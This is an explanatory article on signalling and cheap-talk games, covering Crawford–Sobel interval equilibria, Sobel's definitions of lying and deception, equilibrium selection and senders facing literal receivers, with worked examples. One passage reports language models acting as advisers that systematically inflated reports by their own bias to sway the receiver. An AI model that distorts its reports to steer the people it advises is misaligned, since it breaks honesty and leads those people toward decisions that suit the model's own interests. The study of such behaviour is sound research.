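# Strategic information transmission between learning agents: how senders distort signals when they are rewarded for being believed

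## What is a signalling game, and what counts as distorting a signal?

A signalling game is a mathematical model of communication between two parties, one of whom knows something that matters to both. The informed party sends a message, the other party acts on it, and the action determines what each gets. Economists developed these models from the 1970s on to study job applicants, sellers and expert advisers, whose statements are useful but who have reasons to distort them. Researchers now run the same games with learning algorithms and language models as the players.

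An adviser has tested a product and knows whether it is good or bad. A client, who does not know, has to decide whether to buy it, and the adviser earns a commission if he does. The adviser is the *sender* and the client is the *receiver*. The product's quality is the *state*, which only the sender observes, and whatever she tells the client is the *message*. Each party's *payoff* is a number that depends on the state and on what the client does. In this example, the client gains 1 by buying a good product, loses 2 by buying a bad one and gets 0 by not buying, while the adviser gains 1 from any sale. If half of all products are good, a client who buys without advice loses half a point on average. He should buy only if he thinks the product has at least a two-thirds chance of being good.

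This adviser wants a sale regardless of quality. In many models the conflict is milder, and its size is given by a single number. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) uses the standard version. The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, the receiver picks an action a (how much to spend, say), and the payoffs are −(a − θ)² for the receiver and −(a − θ − b)² for the sender. The *bias* b is the distance between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver, so at b = 0 they want the same action. If quality θ is 0.6 and the bias is 0.1, the client does best to choose 0.6, but the adviser would like him to choose 0.7.

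An *equilibrium* consists of a strategy for the sender (which message to send in each state), a strategy for the receiver (which action to take after each message) and the receiver's beliefs after each message. Neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. Bayes' rule does not determine the receiver's beliefs after a message that the sender never sends, so the modeller has some freedom in choosing them. Partly for that reason, most of these games have several equilibria.

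### Free, costly and checkable messages

Suppose first that the adviser can only talk. She loses nothing by speaking, her words don't bind her, and nobody can verify them. Economists call this *cheap talk*. If the client believed the word "good", she would use it for bad products too, and he would be wrong to believe it. Other words don't help, because she would send whichever message sold the most, whether the product was good or bad. So the client never buys. The simplest equilibrium of this kind is *babbling*, in which the words have no connection with the quality and the client ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, because a sender has no reason to choose her words carefully if the receiver ignores them.

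Messages that don't directly affect payoffs can still carry information when the sender and receiver want the same thing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example. The world is in state A or B with equal probability, and both players earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state. Each earns 0.5 on average without a channel, but 1 with two symbols, one for each state. Either symbol can stand for either state. Babbling remains an equilibrium, so common interest makes communication possible but doesn't guarantee it. When the players' interests only partly align, there are equilibria in which the sender reveals only a range that contains the state.

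Suppose the adviser can now offer a guarantee, and repairs under it cost her 0.2 per sale if the product is good and 1.5 if it is bad. She clears 0.8 on a guaranteed sale of a good product but would lose 0.5 on a bad one, so she guarantees only good products. The client can therefore buy exactly when he sees a guarantee. This is a *separating* equilibrium, in which different states produce different messages, and the guarantee is a *costly signal*, one whose cost depends on the state. The states separate because repairs on a bad product cost more than the sale earns. If those repairs cost only 0.6, the adviser would still clear 0.4 and would offer the guarantee on everything. The result would be *pooling*, with the same message in both states, so the client would be back at even odds and would not buy.

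The third kind of message is one that the client can check, such as a laboratory certificate that nobody can forge. The client knows that an adviser with a good product would show the certificate, and so correctly infers from silence that the product is bad. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, models the general case as a game in which the sender can withhold information but not falsify it. She may name any set of states that contains the true one, but faces a prohibitive penalty for naming a set that leaves it out.

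### Exaggeration, vagueness and omission

A sender who wants to influence the receiver's action can exaggerate, be vague or omit information instead of reporting plainly. Suppose a product's quality is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. An adviser who reports 85 exaggerates. An adviser who reports "somewhere above 50" is vague. Her statement is true, but a client who starts with no idea of the quality will take it to mean about 75. Omission is possible only when the state has more than one part. Suppose the adviser ran a durability test, which went well, and a safety test, which did not, and she reports only the durability result. The client can interpret the missing result much as he interpreted the missing certificate if he knows that she ran both tests, but not if he is unsure whether a second test exists.

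Sobel's definition sorts these cases by the message's meaning and the true state, regardless of what the sender wants or the receiver concludes. Each message has an accepted meaning of the form "the state is in this set". The message is a lie if the true state is outside the set, and true if it is inside. It is the whole truth only if the set contains nothing but the true state. Exaggeration is therefore a lie, while vagueness and omission are true but not the whole truth.

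### A false message need not deceive

Suppose every adviser in a market adds 10 to a product's score, and every client knows it. If the product scores 60, the adviser reports 70, and the client subtracts 10 and acts on 60. The report is false, but the client still believes the right score. Inflated letters of recommendation work the same way when readers discount them correctly, and Sobel classifies such "puffery" as lying that does not deceive. If an honest newcomer then enters the market and reports 60, the client subtracts 10 as usual and acts on 50. The newcomer's report is true, but it leaves the client with a less accurate belief than the usual exaggeration would have.

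| The adviser sees 60 and reports | The client | The client acts on | Is the report false? | Is the belief wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | takes it literally | 60 | no | no |
| 70 | subtracts 10 | 60 | yes | no |
| 70 | takes it literally | 70 | yes | yes |
| 60 | subtracts 10 | 50 | no | yes |

The second row needs two qualifications. If the scale stops at 100, every product above 90 gets the same report, and the client cannot tell them apart. And if exaggeration carries no penalty, always adding 10 is not an equilibrium for a biased adviser, because once clients subtract 10, she gains by adding 20. A fixed exaggeration can last when larger exaggerations carry larger penalties.

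More generally, the words alone do not show whether a sender is distorting a signal. In a cheap-talk equilibrium, the sender can swap the labels on her messages and the receiver can swap his readings to match, which gives another equilibrium with the same actions in every state. Sobel uses this to prove that any equilibrium in which messages affect the action has a version in which the sender lies. In the standard biased-sender model, any equilibrium outcome also has a version in which she tells only the truth, though she leaves some of it out in at least some states. Both versions convey the same information and give the same payoffs, so counting false statements would distinguish between situations that are the same for everyone involved.

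By Sobel's definition, a message is deceptive if another message the sender could have sent would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. "Closer" means that the belief after the deceptive message is a mixture of the belief after the alternative and some belief that rules out the true state. A client who ignores everything his adviser says may be badly wrong about the product, but the adviser has not deceived him, because no other message would have changed his beliefs. A separating equilibrium also contains no deception, because every message in it leads to the right belief.

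The right baseline for judging deception is debatable. Under Sobel's test, partial disclosure is deceptive whenever full disclosure was possible, even if the receiver ends up knowing more than he did at the start. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises a related puzzle about a predator that copies its prey's mating flash. Once the prey has adapted, the flash is equally likely to come from a mate or a predator, and it is unclear whether a signal the prey already allows for is still deceptive. On Sobel's account, that depends on whether the predator could have sent another signal that would have left the prey better informed. This seems the right test, but it means that nobody can classify a signal without knowing the alternatives.

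A message's effect on beliefs also doesn't show whether it harms the receiver. If the product is bad and the adviser raises the client's estimate that it is good from 10 per cent to 50, she has misled him but not harmed him, because he buys only if his estimate reaches two-thirds. Sobel uses a separate term, damage, for a message that leads the receiver to a worse decision than another message would have.

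In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) penalize the sender separately for untrue words and for wrong beliefs. The first penalty grows with the distance between her report and the report that the language prescribes, and the second grows with the distance between the belief she induces and her own best estimate. The language is imperfect, just as grades and job titles are imperfect records of a candidate's ability. In their model, a heavier penalty on untrue words makes reports less inflated but also less informative, because the sender passes on more of the noise in the language. A heavier penalty on wrong beliefs makes reports more informative, because she filters out more of that noise, but she also inflates them more, by an amount the receiver can predict. The model assumes normally distributed quantities and linear reports, so the exact trade-off may not carry over to other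 settings, but the results show that literal truth and accurate belief can conflict.

This distinction affects how we interpret experiments, because the same exaggeration can mislead one receiver and not another. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), language models played the adviser with the quadratic payoffs above and mostly reported the state plus their own bias. Taken literally, those messages systematically exaggerate the state. But the receiver was a statistical decoder fitted to the messages, and it subtracted the constant bias, so the sender gained nothing by exaggerating. A *literal receiver*, one that takes messages at face value, would have done almost exactly what the sender wanted.

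### Measuring how much a message reveals

Researchers often summarise a sender's rule by its *normalised mutual information*, the share of the uncertainty about the state that the message removes. Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The measure is

(H(state) − H(state given message)) / H(state).

It equals 1 if the message pins down the state and 0 if the two are unrelated, as in babbling.

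In the earlier example, the product is good or bad with equal probability, so H(state) is 1 bit. Suppose the adviser always calls a good product "good" and calls a bad one "good" half the time. (This rule is only for the arithmetic. If she were free to choose, she would say "good" every time.) One client in four hears "bad" and knows the product is bad. The other three hear "good" and should put the chance of a good product at two-thirds, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so the normalised mutual information is 1 − 0.689 = 0.31, to two decimal places.

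That 0.31 is worth nothing to the client. If he buys whenever he hears "good", he gains 1 on half of the products and loses 2 on a quarter of them, so he averages zero, the same as if he never bought. The adviser sells three-quarters of the products. Under full revelation she would sell half, and the client would average 0.5. Only the payoffs show that all the benefit goes to the adviser, even though her message removes nearly a third of the client's uncertainty.

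The measure also gives equal weight to information about every part of the scale, as Condorelli and Furlan point out, whereas payoffs do not. Condorelli and Furlan use six equally likely states, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A sender with two messages could use one for the lower three states and the other for the upper three, or could alternate between them from one state to the next. Both rules score 0.39, but the receiver's average squared error is 0.027 under the first and 0.107 under the second, compared with 0.117 with no information.

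A score calculated only from states and messages doesn't measure how the receiver responds. A sender who always adds 10 scores a perfect 1 (leaving aside the top of the scale) whether the client corrects for the addition or believes the inflated number. Payoffs alone don't show whether the messages mattered, because two players may earn well by coordinating in some other way. Garrido-Merchán therefore wants evidence both that messages depend on the state and that actions depend on messages.

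Free-form language adds a practical difficulty because someone has to turn the sentences into numbers first. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that their original decoder put interval numbers ("Interval 7") and interval endpoints (0.51) on the same scale. For one model at one level of bias, the score was 0.17 before they fixed the decoder and 0.54 afterward, using the same messages.

### Senders that learn

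Equilibrium is a condition on strategies and doesn't explain how anyone comes to play them. A learning agent gets its strategy from experience, by trying messages or actions and shifting towards those that have been rewarded. The sender that Condorelli and Furlan simulate is little more than a table with a running estimate of the reward from each message in each state. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another, which is called *exploration*. The table contains no description of the game, no model of the receiver's motives and no accepted meanings for the messages. When messages are free, the sender can learn about them only from how the receiver responds. Such an agent can mislead its partner without any notion of a lie, so the most common philosophical definition of lying doesn't apply to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's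 *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, that definition requires an intention that the other person believe the untruth. Sobel's formal tests need only the states, the messages, their accepted meanings if they have any, and the receiver's beliefs, or its actions if its beliefs aren't available. The receiver need not be the same kind of learner. In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a reinforcement-learning sender faces a sophisticated receiver, which knows how the sender behaves and corrects for it but considers only the current round.

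## How much can a biased sender reveal when messages are free?

The adviser who earned a commission on every sale could reveal nothing with free messages. A sender whose interests are closer to the receiver's can reveal something. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium she divides the range of possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true state. Thomas Schelling had contrasted talk between partners with talk between opponents in 1960, and according to Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, Crawford and Sobel started from the cases in between.

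The standard version has the quadratic payoffs introduced above, so each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the one it wants. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both parties know the bias b, which is positive. Unlike the adviser on commission, this adviser wants an action that depends on what she has seen. With b = 0.12, she wants 0.32 when the state is 0.2 and 0.92 when the state is 0.8. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) gives this dependence as a necessary condition for free messages to mean anything.

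### Why full revelation fails

If the client took every report as exact, an adviser who saw 0.6 would report 0.6 + b and get the action she wants. She has the same temptation in nearly every state, however small b is, so a client who knows her bias can't keep believing her. Subtracting b doesn't help him, just as subtracting 10 points didn't help earlier.

The adviser therefore has to be vague, and a short argument in both Sobel's and Wolitzky's lectures shows that she must be quite vague. For any two actions that the client chooses in equilibrium, there is a state t in which the adviser is indifferent between them. With quadratic losses, her ideal action in that state, t + b, lies halfway between the two. She prefers the lower action in states below t and the higher one in states above t. A client who receives a message leading to the lower action can therefore infer that the state is at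 most t, so he will not choose an action above t. This puts the lower action at least b below the halfway point, so the two actions are at least 2b apart. With b = 0.12, at most five actions fit between 0 and 1 at that spacing, so the client chooses among at most five actions however many different messages the adviser can send.

### How long the intervals are

The true limit is lower than five. A client who learns only that the state lies in some interval will choose its midpoint, because every state in the interval is equally likely and his loss is quadratic. Let t now be the boundary between an interval of length L and the next one up, of length L′. The lower message leads to the action t − L/2 and the upper message to t + L′/2. At the boundary the adviser must be indifferent, so her ideal action t + b must be equally far from both:

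L/2 + b = L′/2 − b, and so L′ = L + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. An adviser below a boundary then strictly prefers the lower message, and one above it strictly prefers the upper message, so no other condition is needed at that boundary. If the intervals were equally long, an adviser just below a boundary would claim to be above it. The upper interval has to be long enough that the client's response to it overshoots what that adviser wants. Low claims are therefore more precise than high ones.

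N intervals with lengths L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on must add up to 1, which gives

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

The first interval must have positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The maximum number of intervals is the largest N that satisfies this inequality, which is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b) rounded up to a whole number. The n-th boundary lies at n/N − 2n(N − n)b. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives mirror-image versions of these formulas because he gives the bias to the receiver, and each of his intervals is shorter than the one before it by four times the bias.

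Messages can divide the states into two intervals only if the bias b is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. When b is 1/4 or more, only babbling is possible. The lowest state shows why. A client who hears nothing useful chooses 0.5, and one who knows that the state is 0 chooses 0. An adviser with the worst product and a bias of 1/4 wants the client to choose 0.25, so she is indifferent between these two choices. With any larger bias, she would rather leave the client ignorant than admit that her product is the worst, and advisers with better products have even less reason to make a low claim.

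### A worked example with b = 0.12

An adviser with b = 0.12 can use at most two intervals, because three would need a bias below 0.083. The boundary between the two is at ½ − 2 × 0.12 = 0.26. She sends one message, say "low", when the state is below 0.26 and another, "high", when it is above. The client responds with the midpoint of the interval, which is 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high".

At the boundary her ideal action is 0.26 + 0.12 = 0.38, which is 0.25 from each action, so she is indifferent, as required. At 0.2 she wants 0.32 and prefers 0.13, which misses by 0.19, to 0.63, which misses by 0.31. At 0.3 she wants 0.42 and prefers 0.63, but the client would be better off with 0.13 because it is closer to 0.3. The same is true of every state between 0.26 and 0.38. He can't avoid this because the same message covers every state from 0.26 to 1.

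The client's expected loss is the average variance of the state within the interval the adviser reports. An interval of length L contributes L³/12, so the total is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 = 0.0352. The adviser's expected loss is higher by b² = 0.0144. The difference is constant because the client always acts on his best estimate, so his errors average out to zero. His average action is therefore 0.5 in every equilibrium, although the adviser would prefer 0.62.

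| | Client's expected loss | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |
| Two intervals | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Full revelation (not an equilibrium) | 0 | 0.0144 |

The last column shows, surprisingly, that the adviser's loss would fall from 0.0496 to 0.0144 if the client learned the state exactly, even though he would then never choose the action she wants. The client allows for her incentive to exaggerate, so on average it gains her nothing, and it prevents her from being precise when precision would help them both. She would do better if she could commit, before seeing the state, to reporting it exactly. This calculation assumes that the client knows her strategy, and it would change if he took her messages literally.

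Messages become finer as the bias shrinks, but only slowly. The error in the last column is the square root of the client's expected loss, in the same units as the bias.

| Bias | Intervals | Shortest and longest | Client's expected loss | Client's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 and 0.74 | 0.0352 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.53 | 0.0159 | 0.13 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04 and 0.36 | 0.0065 | 0.08 |
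| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 and 0.26 | 0.0033 | 0.06 |

If an adviser wants the client to go just one hundredth of the scale too high (a bias b of 0.01), the client's typical error is almost six times that size. For small biases, the client's loss is roughly b/3. The adviser loses this amount too, plus b² from the disagreement itself. Since b² is far smaller than b/3, almost all of her loss comes from not being believed.

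### When the bias or the state is less simple

Much of this carries over to other distributions and to biases that vary with the state. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) approximates the most efficient equilibria when the bias is small and finds that the length of an interval shrinks with the square root of the bias. Messages grow coarser in the direction of the bias, as they do above, but the distribution also matters. If high states are more likely than low ones, the client chooses an action closer to the top of each interval. This acts like a bias of his own and offsets part of the adviser's.

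Closer interests improve communication in the uniform-quadratic case, and Dilmé shows that for small biases they also do so when the parties' aims move closer by the same amount in every state. But bringing their aims closer in only some states can make communication worse. In his example, a central banker talks to the private sector. A replacement who is just as tough on high inflation but more lenient on low inflation may convey less, and everyone may be worse off.

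When the state has more than one part, even a seller who cares only about making a sale may have something credible to say. Wolitzky describes an example due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, each with a value to the buyer drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, since she earns the same from either. If she names the better one, its expected value is 2/3, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The result may be fragile, though. Wolitzky points out that the seller's message depends on a fact she doesn't care about, so a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what she recommends.

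### Several equilibria, and which one both sides prefer

The inequality 2N(N − 1)b < 1 sets the maximum number of intervals, N, but equilibria with fewer intervals also exist. An adviser and client who could sustain five intervals could also settle on four, three or two, or on babbling. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that partition equilibria exist. They gave a counter-example to the faulty steps and a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds. The uniform-quadratic case does not depend on the faulty steps, because the formula for the boundaries constructs each equilibrium directly.

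Some differences between these equilibria are harmless, such as the swapping of labels described earlier. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) identifies a second harmless difference, in how the client would respond to messages that nobody sends. The differences that matter are in which action the client takes in each state, because they determine how much the client learns.

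Before the adviser sees the state, both parties rank the equilibria in the same order. Adding up the variances for N intervals gives the client an expected loss of 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss from N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal. Going from N − 1 intervals to N lowers the total exactly when 2N(N − 1)b < 1, which is also the condition for the N-th interval to exist. So every additional interval that the adviser's incentives allow reduces the client's expected loss, and also the adviser's, since the two differ by a constant.

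Once the sender has seen the state, she may no longer prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. With b = 0.12 and a state of 0.38, babbling gives her exactly the action she wants, 0.5, while the two-interval equilibrium gives her 0.63. She prefers babbling whenever the state lies between 0.195 and 0.445, which is a quarter of the time. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, therefore conclude that even if both sides prefer the finest equilibrium before the state is known, this is not a compelling reason to expect it. They also object to calling it "most informative", because adding an interval moves the old boundaries. With b = 0.05, the two-interval equilibrium has its boundary at 0.4, and the three-interval one has boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. With three intervals the receiver usually knows more, but when the state is in the middle interval he can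 no longer tell whether it is above or below 0.4.

### Arguments for the finest equilibrium

Game theorists usually discard implausible equilibria by asking what the receiver would believe after an unexpected message. This method fails when messages are free, because any equilibrium outcome can be produced by an equilibrium that uses every available message, leaving none unexpected. Joseph Farrell proposed a stronger test, in which new words are always available and the receiver must take certain new claims at face value. When the uniform-quadratic case has more than one equilibrium, this test eliminates all of them.

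Chen and colleagues propose a milder test called *no incentive to separate*. An equilibrium passes if the sender in the lowest state likes her outcome at least as well as the one she would get if the receiver knew the truth. With b = 0.12, that sender wants an action of 0.12. Babbling fails because it gives her 0.5, and she would rather prove that her product is worthless and get 0. The two-interval equilibrium gives her 0.13, so it passes easily.

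In the uniform-quadratic case, the test always picks the equilibrium with the most intervals. The lowest sender gets L/2, half the length of the first interval, and prefers this to 0 as long as L is no more than 4b. If L is more than 4b, another interval fits, so an equilibrium passes exactly when it has as many intervals as possible. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for every game that meets a regularity condition, under which a longer first interval pushes all later boundaries up. Without that condition, several equilibria may pass, but at least one always does.

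The test relies on the lowest sender's preferences because a claim to be in the lowest state is easy to believe. An upward-biased sender in a higher state would rather reveal her true state than be taken for the lowest. Chen and colleagues support this intuition by altering the game slightly. They either let a few senders always tell the truth and a few receivers always believe what they are told, or give the sender a small penalty for lying. As these changes shrink to nothing, the equilibria approach ones that pass the test, provided that higher states never lead to lower messages and higher messages never lead to lower actions. Wolitzky considers it unsettled how much of the selection would survive with only the ordering conditions or only the small changes to the game.

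Gordon and colleagues drop the slight honesty but still have both parties treat the messages as ranked from low to high. Each party repeatedly adopts its best response to the other's last strategy. Suppose the adviser with b = 0.12 has two messages and starts by saying "low" when the state is below 0.5 and "high" otherwise. The client responds with 0.25 to "low" and 0.75 to "high". Her ideal action is halfway between those when the state is 0.38, so she moves her cutoff there. He then responds with 0.19 and 0.69, and she moves it to 0.32, then 0.29 after his next response. The cutoff approaches 0.26, and each move halves the remaining distance.

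The process also escapes from babbling, where the adviser says "high" in every state. Because messages are ranked, the client must interpret the unused word "low" as coming from the very bottom of the scale, and would respond to it with 0. An adviser with a poor product prefers that response, so her cutoff rises from 0 to 0.13, then 0.195, and again approaches 0.26. Gordon and colleagues prove that under the regularity condition the process reaches the finest equilibrium from any starting point. Repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies, those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, leads to the same equilibrium. If the condition fails, the outcome of the process may depend on the starting point.

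When there are more messages than the adviser needs, only the highest ones stay in use. On a five-point scale, the adviser with b = 0.12 would give a four to every product below 0.26 and a five to all the others. The ratings look inflated, but the client isn't fooled. The inflation results from the dynamics and doesn't have to be assumed.

These results depend heavily on the ranking. If the client can respond to the unused word "low" with 0.5, as he does to "high", no sender gains by using it and babbling persists. People who share a language plausibly start with such a ranking, but a learning algorithm whose messages begin as arbitrary symbols does not. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the algorithm will move away from babbling.

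The direction of the bias matters too. In *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, Gordon (2011) studies which equilibria the best-response process returns to after a small disturbance. With an upward bias, it again returns to the finest equilibrium. A sender with an inward bias, such as an adviser who dislikes extremes, wants a higher action than the receiver does when the state is very low and a lower one when it is very high. The stable equilibrium may then have one action fewer than the maximum, and it always does if the game is symmetric around the middle state. With an outward bias, where the sender wants more extreme actions than the receiver at both ends, the number of intervals has no maximum.

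### What changes when there are only a few possible states

Simulations and experiments generally use a short list of states instead of a continuous range, and this can reverse the first result. Full revelation failed above because the adviser could exaggerate by exactly as much as she liked. If states come in steps of size d, the smallest exaggeration moves a believing client's action by d. For an adviser with bias b, the action would then miss her ideal by d − b instead of b. That is no improvement if b is at most d/2, so full revelation is possible when the bias is that small.

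Wolitzky's example has four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. Full revelation fails because the bias is more than half the gap between neighboring states. In state 0, the adviser would claim 1/4 so that the client's action missed her ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. If the four states are equally likely, splitting them into two pairs also fails. The client would respond with 1/8 and 5/8, and the adviser in state 1/4, who wants 7/16, would join the upper pair. She can, however, reveal state 0 and group the other three, and the client then chooses 0 or 1/2. As in the continuous model, the high message is less precise than the low one.

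What counts as good communication depends heavily on the step size. Condorelli and Furlan use a grid of six states from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so full revelation is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.1. Learners that communicated perfectly on this grid at such a bias would be doing no more than theory allows. With a continuous state and a bias of 0.1, the adviser can distinguish at most two intervals. On a grid with steps of 0.01, any bias above 0.005 would rule out full revelation.

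A grid also weakens the arguments for choosing one equilibrium. Chen and colleagues consider three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, with a bias below 1/4. Babbling fails their test, but full revelation passes, and so does an equilibrium in which the sender reveals state 0 and pools the other two.

A grid also allows new kinds of equilibrium. In the continuous model the sender is indifferent only at the boundaries, which have probability zero. On a grid she may be indifferent in a state that occurs often, and she can then randomise. Take the same three states and a bias of 0.2, and suppose that in state 0 she says "low" three times in four and "middle" otherwise, while in the other two states she says "middle" and "high" respectively. The client responds to "low" with 0 and to "middle" with 0.4. Both are equally far from the sender's ideal of 0.2 in state 0, so she is willing to randomise.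 The message "middle" now covers part of state 0 and all of state 1/2, so the messages do not divide the states into separate intervals. Frug (2016), in *A note on optimal cheap talk equilibria in a discrete state space*, shows that considering only interval equilibria on a grid misses some equilibria. But if payoffs are single-peaked and concave, as is usual, and the bias is upward, the best equilibrium for the receiver always divides the states into intervals, so it is enough to consider those when looking for the most a sender can reveal.

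## When does exaggeration pay the sender?

Suppose the adviser wants the client's action to be as high as possible, whatever the product is like. She would always send whichever message led to the highest action, so free messages give her no influence over a sophisticated client, just as when she earned a commission on every sale. Smith concludes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk* that all the messages the adviser uses must lead to the same action, which is the client's estimate before he heard anything.

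The client can still learn things that make no difference to the adviser. In Smith's example, all qualities are equally likely, and the adviser says "tea" if the quality is near either end of the scale and "coffee" if it is in the middle. If the middle covers half the scale, her word gives the client one bit of information, but his estimate of the quality is 0.5 after either word.

### Messages that earn the sender the same

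A sender whose preferences don't depend on the state is credible only if every message she uses gives her the same payoff. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, prove that when the state has two or more parts, she can always find messages that meet this condition and still influence the receiver. In one of their examples, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are. Its payoff is four times the audience's estimate of the first scandal's seriousness, plus the audience's estimate of the second's, so it wants to exaggerate both, especially the first.

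Suppose a straight line through the centre divides the square of possible states, and the network reports only which side the true state is on. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two sides, so the message that had the higher payoff at the start has the lower one at the end. At some angle in between, the two payoffs must be equal. If the scandals are independent and every degree of seriousness is equally likely, the network should play up the second scandal when its seriousness exceeds 0.32 plus 0.36 times that of the first. The audience then estimates the seriousness of the first scandal at 0.44 and the second at 0.74. If the network plays up the first scandal instead, the estimates are 0.56 and 0.26. The network's payoff is 2.5 in both cases. Because the audience knows that the network prefers to push the first scandal, it raises its estimate of that one only slightly when the network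 plays it up.

The network would also get 2.5 by sending no message, so its credible message gains it nothing. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that talk helps a sender who prefers extreme estimates to middling ones (one with *quasiconvex* preferences) and hurts a sender with the reverse preference. The seller of two goods described earlier gains because she needs only one of them to look attractive. A defence lawyer can gain in the same way if conviction requires a unanimous jury. Suppose one group of jurors cares about whether the defendant did it and another about whether he deserves punishment, and each group votes to convict with a probability equal to its estimate of the case's strength on its issue. Without advice, both estimates are 1/2 and the chance of conviction is 1/4. If the lawyer says which part of the case is weaker, the estimates become 1/3 and 2/3 and the chance falls to 2/9,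 so a prosecutor with the same information would do better to stay silent.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that a sender can also gain credibility by making its self-serving message less informative. A think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, with even odds on which is which. Its payoff is 2 if he passes the second, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. He passes a reform only if he is at least three-quarters sure it is good. He can't trust the think tank to name the good reform, because it would always name the second. Suppose it instead recommends the second whenever that one is good and also one time in three when it is bad. When it recommends the second, he is then exactly three-quarters sure that reform is good, so he is indifferent between passing it and passing neither. If he follows that recommendation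 half the time, the think tank gets 1 on average from either recommendation, so it gains nothing by switching.

Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a sender can reach a given payoff above what she gets when the receiver learns nothing if and only if some way of informing the receiver, credible or not, would give her at least that payoff after every message. The think tank can therefore reach a payoff of 1, because revealing the truth would earn it 1 or 2. If it could commit to its rule in advance, the lawmaker could follow every recommendation, and the think tank would earn 5/3 on average. With only one possible reform, it could gain nothing by talking.

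Even when only one quantity is at issue, a sender can influence the receiver if she doesn't always want his estimate of it to be higher. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a broker earns a fee on the size of an investor's trade, whether he buys or sells. If his current holding equals his average estimate of the ideal holding, she can credibly tell him whether the ideal is above or below the median, because both messages lead to equally large trades.

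### What literal clients change

So far the client has always known what each message means in equilibrium. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) supposes instead that he is a literal receiver with some probability q, and that the adviser can't tell whether he is. The adviser who always wants a higher action can now gain simply by reporting 1 for every product. Sophisticated clients ignore her and choose 0.5, while literal ones choose 1. If half of the clients are literal, the average action rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

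An adviser with bias b has to be more careful, because a literal client who believes too large a number will overshoot even her ideal. Suppose she reports the state plus an amount j, and sophisticated clients subtract the amount k that they expect. A sophisticated client's action is then j − k above the state and a literal client's is j above it, while she wants it to be b above. Her expected loss is

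(1 − q)(j − k − b)² + q(j − b)²,

and the best j is b + (1 − q)k.

If b = 0.12, q = 0.5 and sophisticated clients expect honesty, she adds 0.12. Once they subtract 0.12, her best addition is 0.18, and once they subtract 0.18, it is 0.21. Each step halves the remaining distance to 0.24, where the amount she adds equals the amount they subtract. In general, the inflation settles at k = b/q. Kartik and colleagues reach the same formula by solving for a strategy the sender would not deviate from. With no literal clients, each step would add another 0.12 and the process would never settle.

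At k = b/q sophisticated clients recover the state exactly, so their action is b below what the adviser wants. Literal clients overshoot her ideal by b/q − b. Her expected loss is therefore

(1 − q)b² + q(b/q − b)² = b²(1 − q)/q.

If she always told the truth and everyone believed her, her loss would be b². Exaggerating reduces her loss below b² only if more than half of her clients are literal.

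| Share of literal clients (b = 0.12) | Inflation | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.0048 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.0432 |
| 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.1296 |
| Universal honesty | 0 | 0.0144 |

When literal clients are rare, the adviser would be better off if nobody exaggerated, but she can't bring that about alone. With b = 0.12 and q = 0.5, if she reported the truth while sophisticated clients still subtracted 0.24, her loss would be 0.072, five times her loss when she exaggerates. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds the same problem for senders who are directly penalized for lying.

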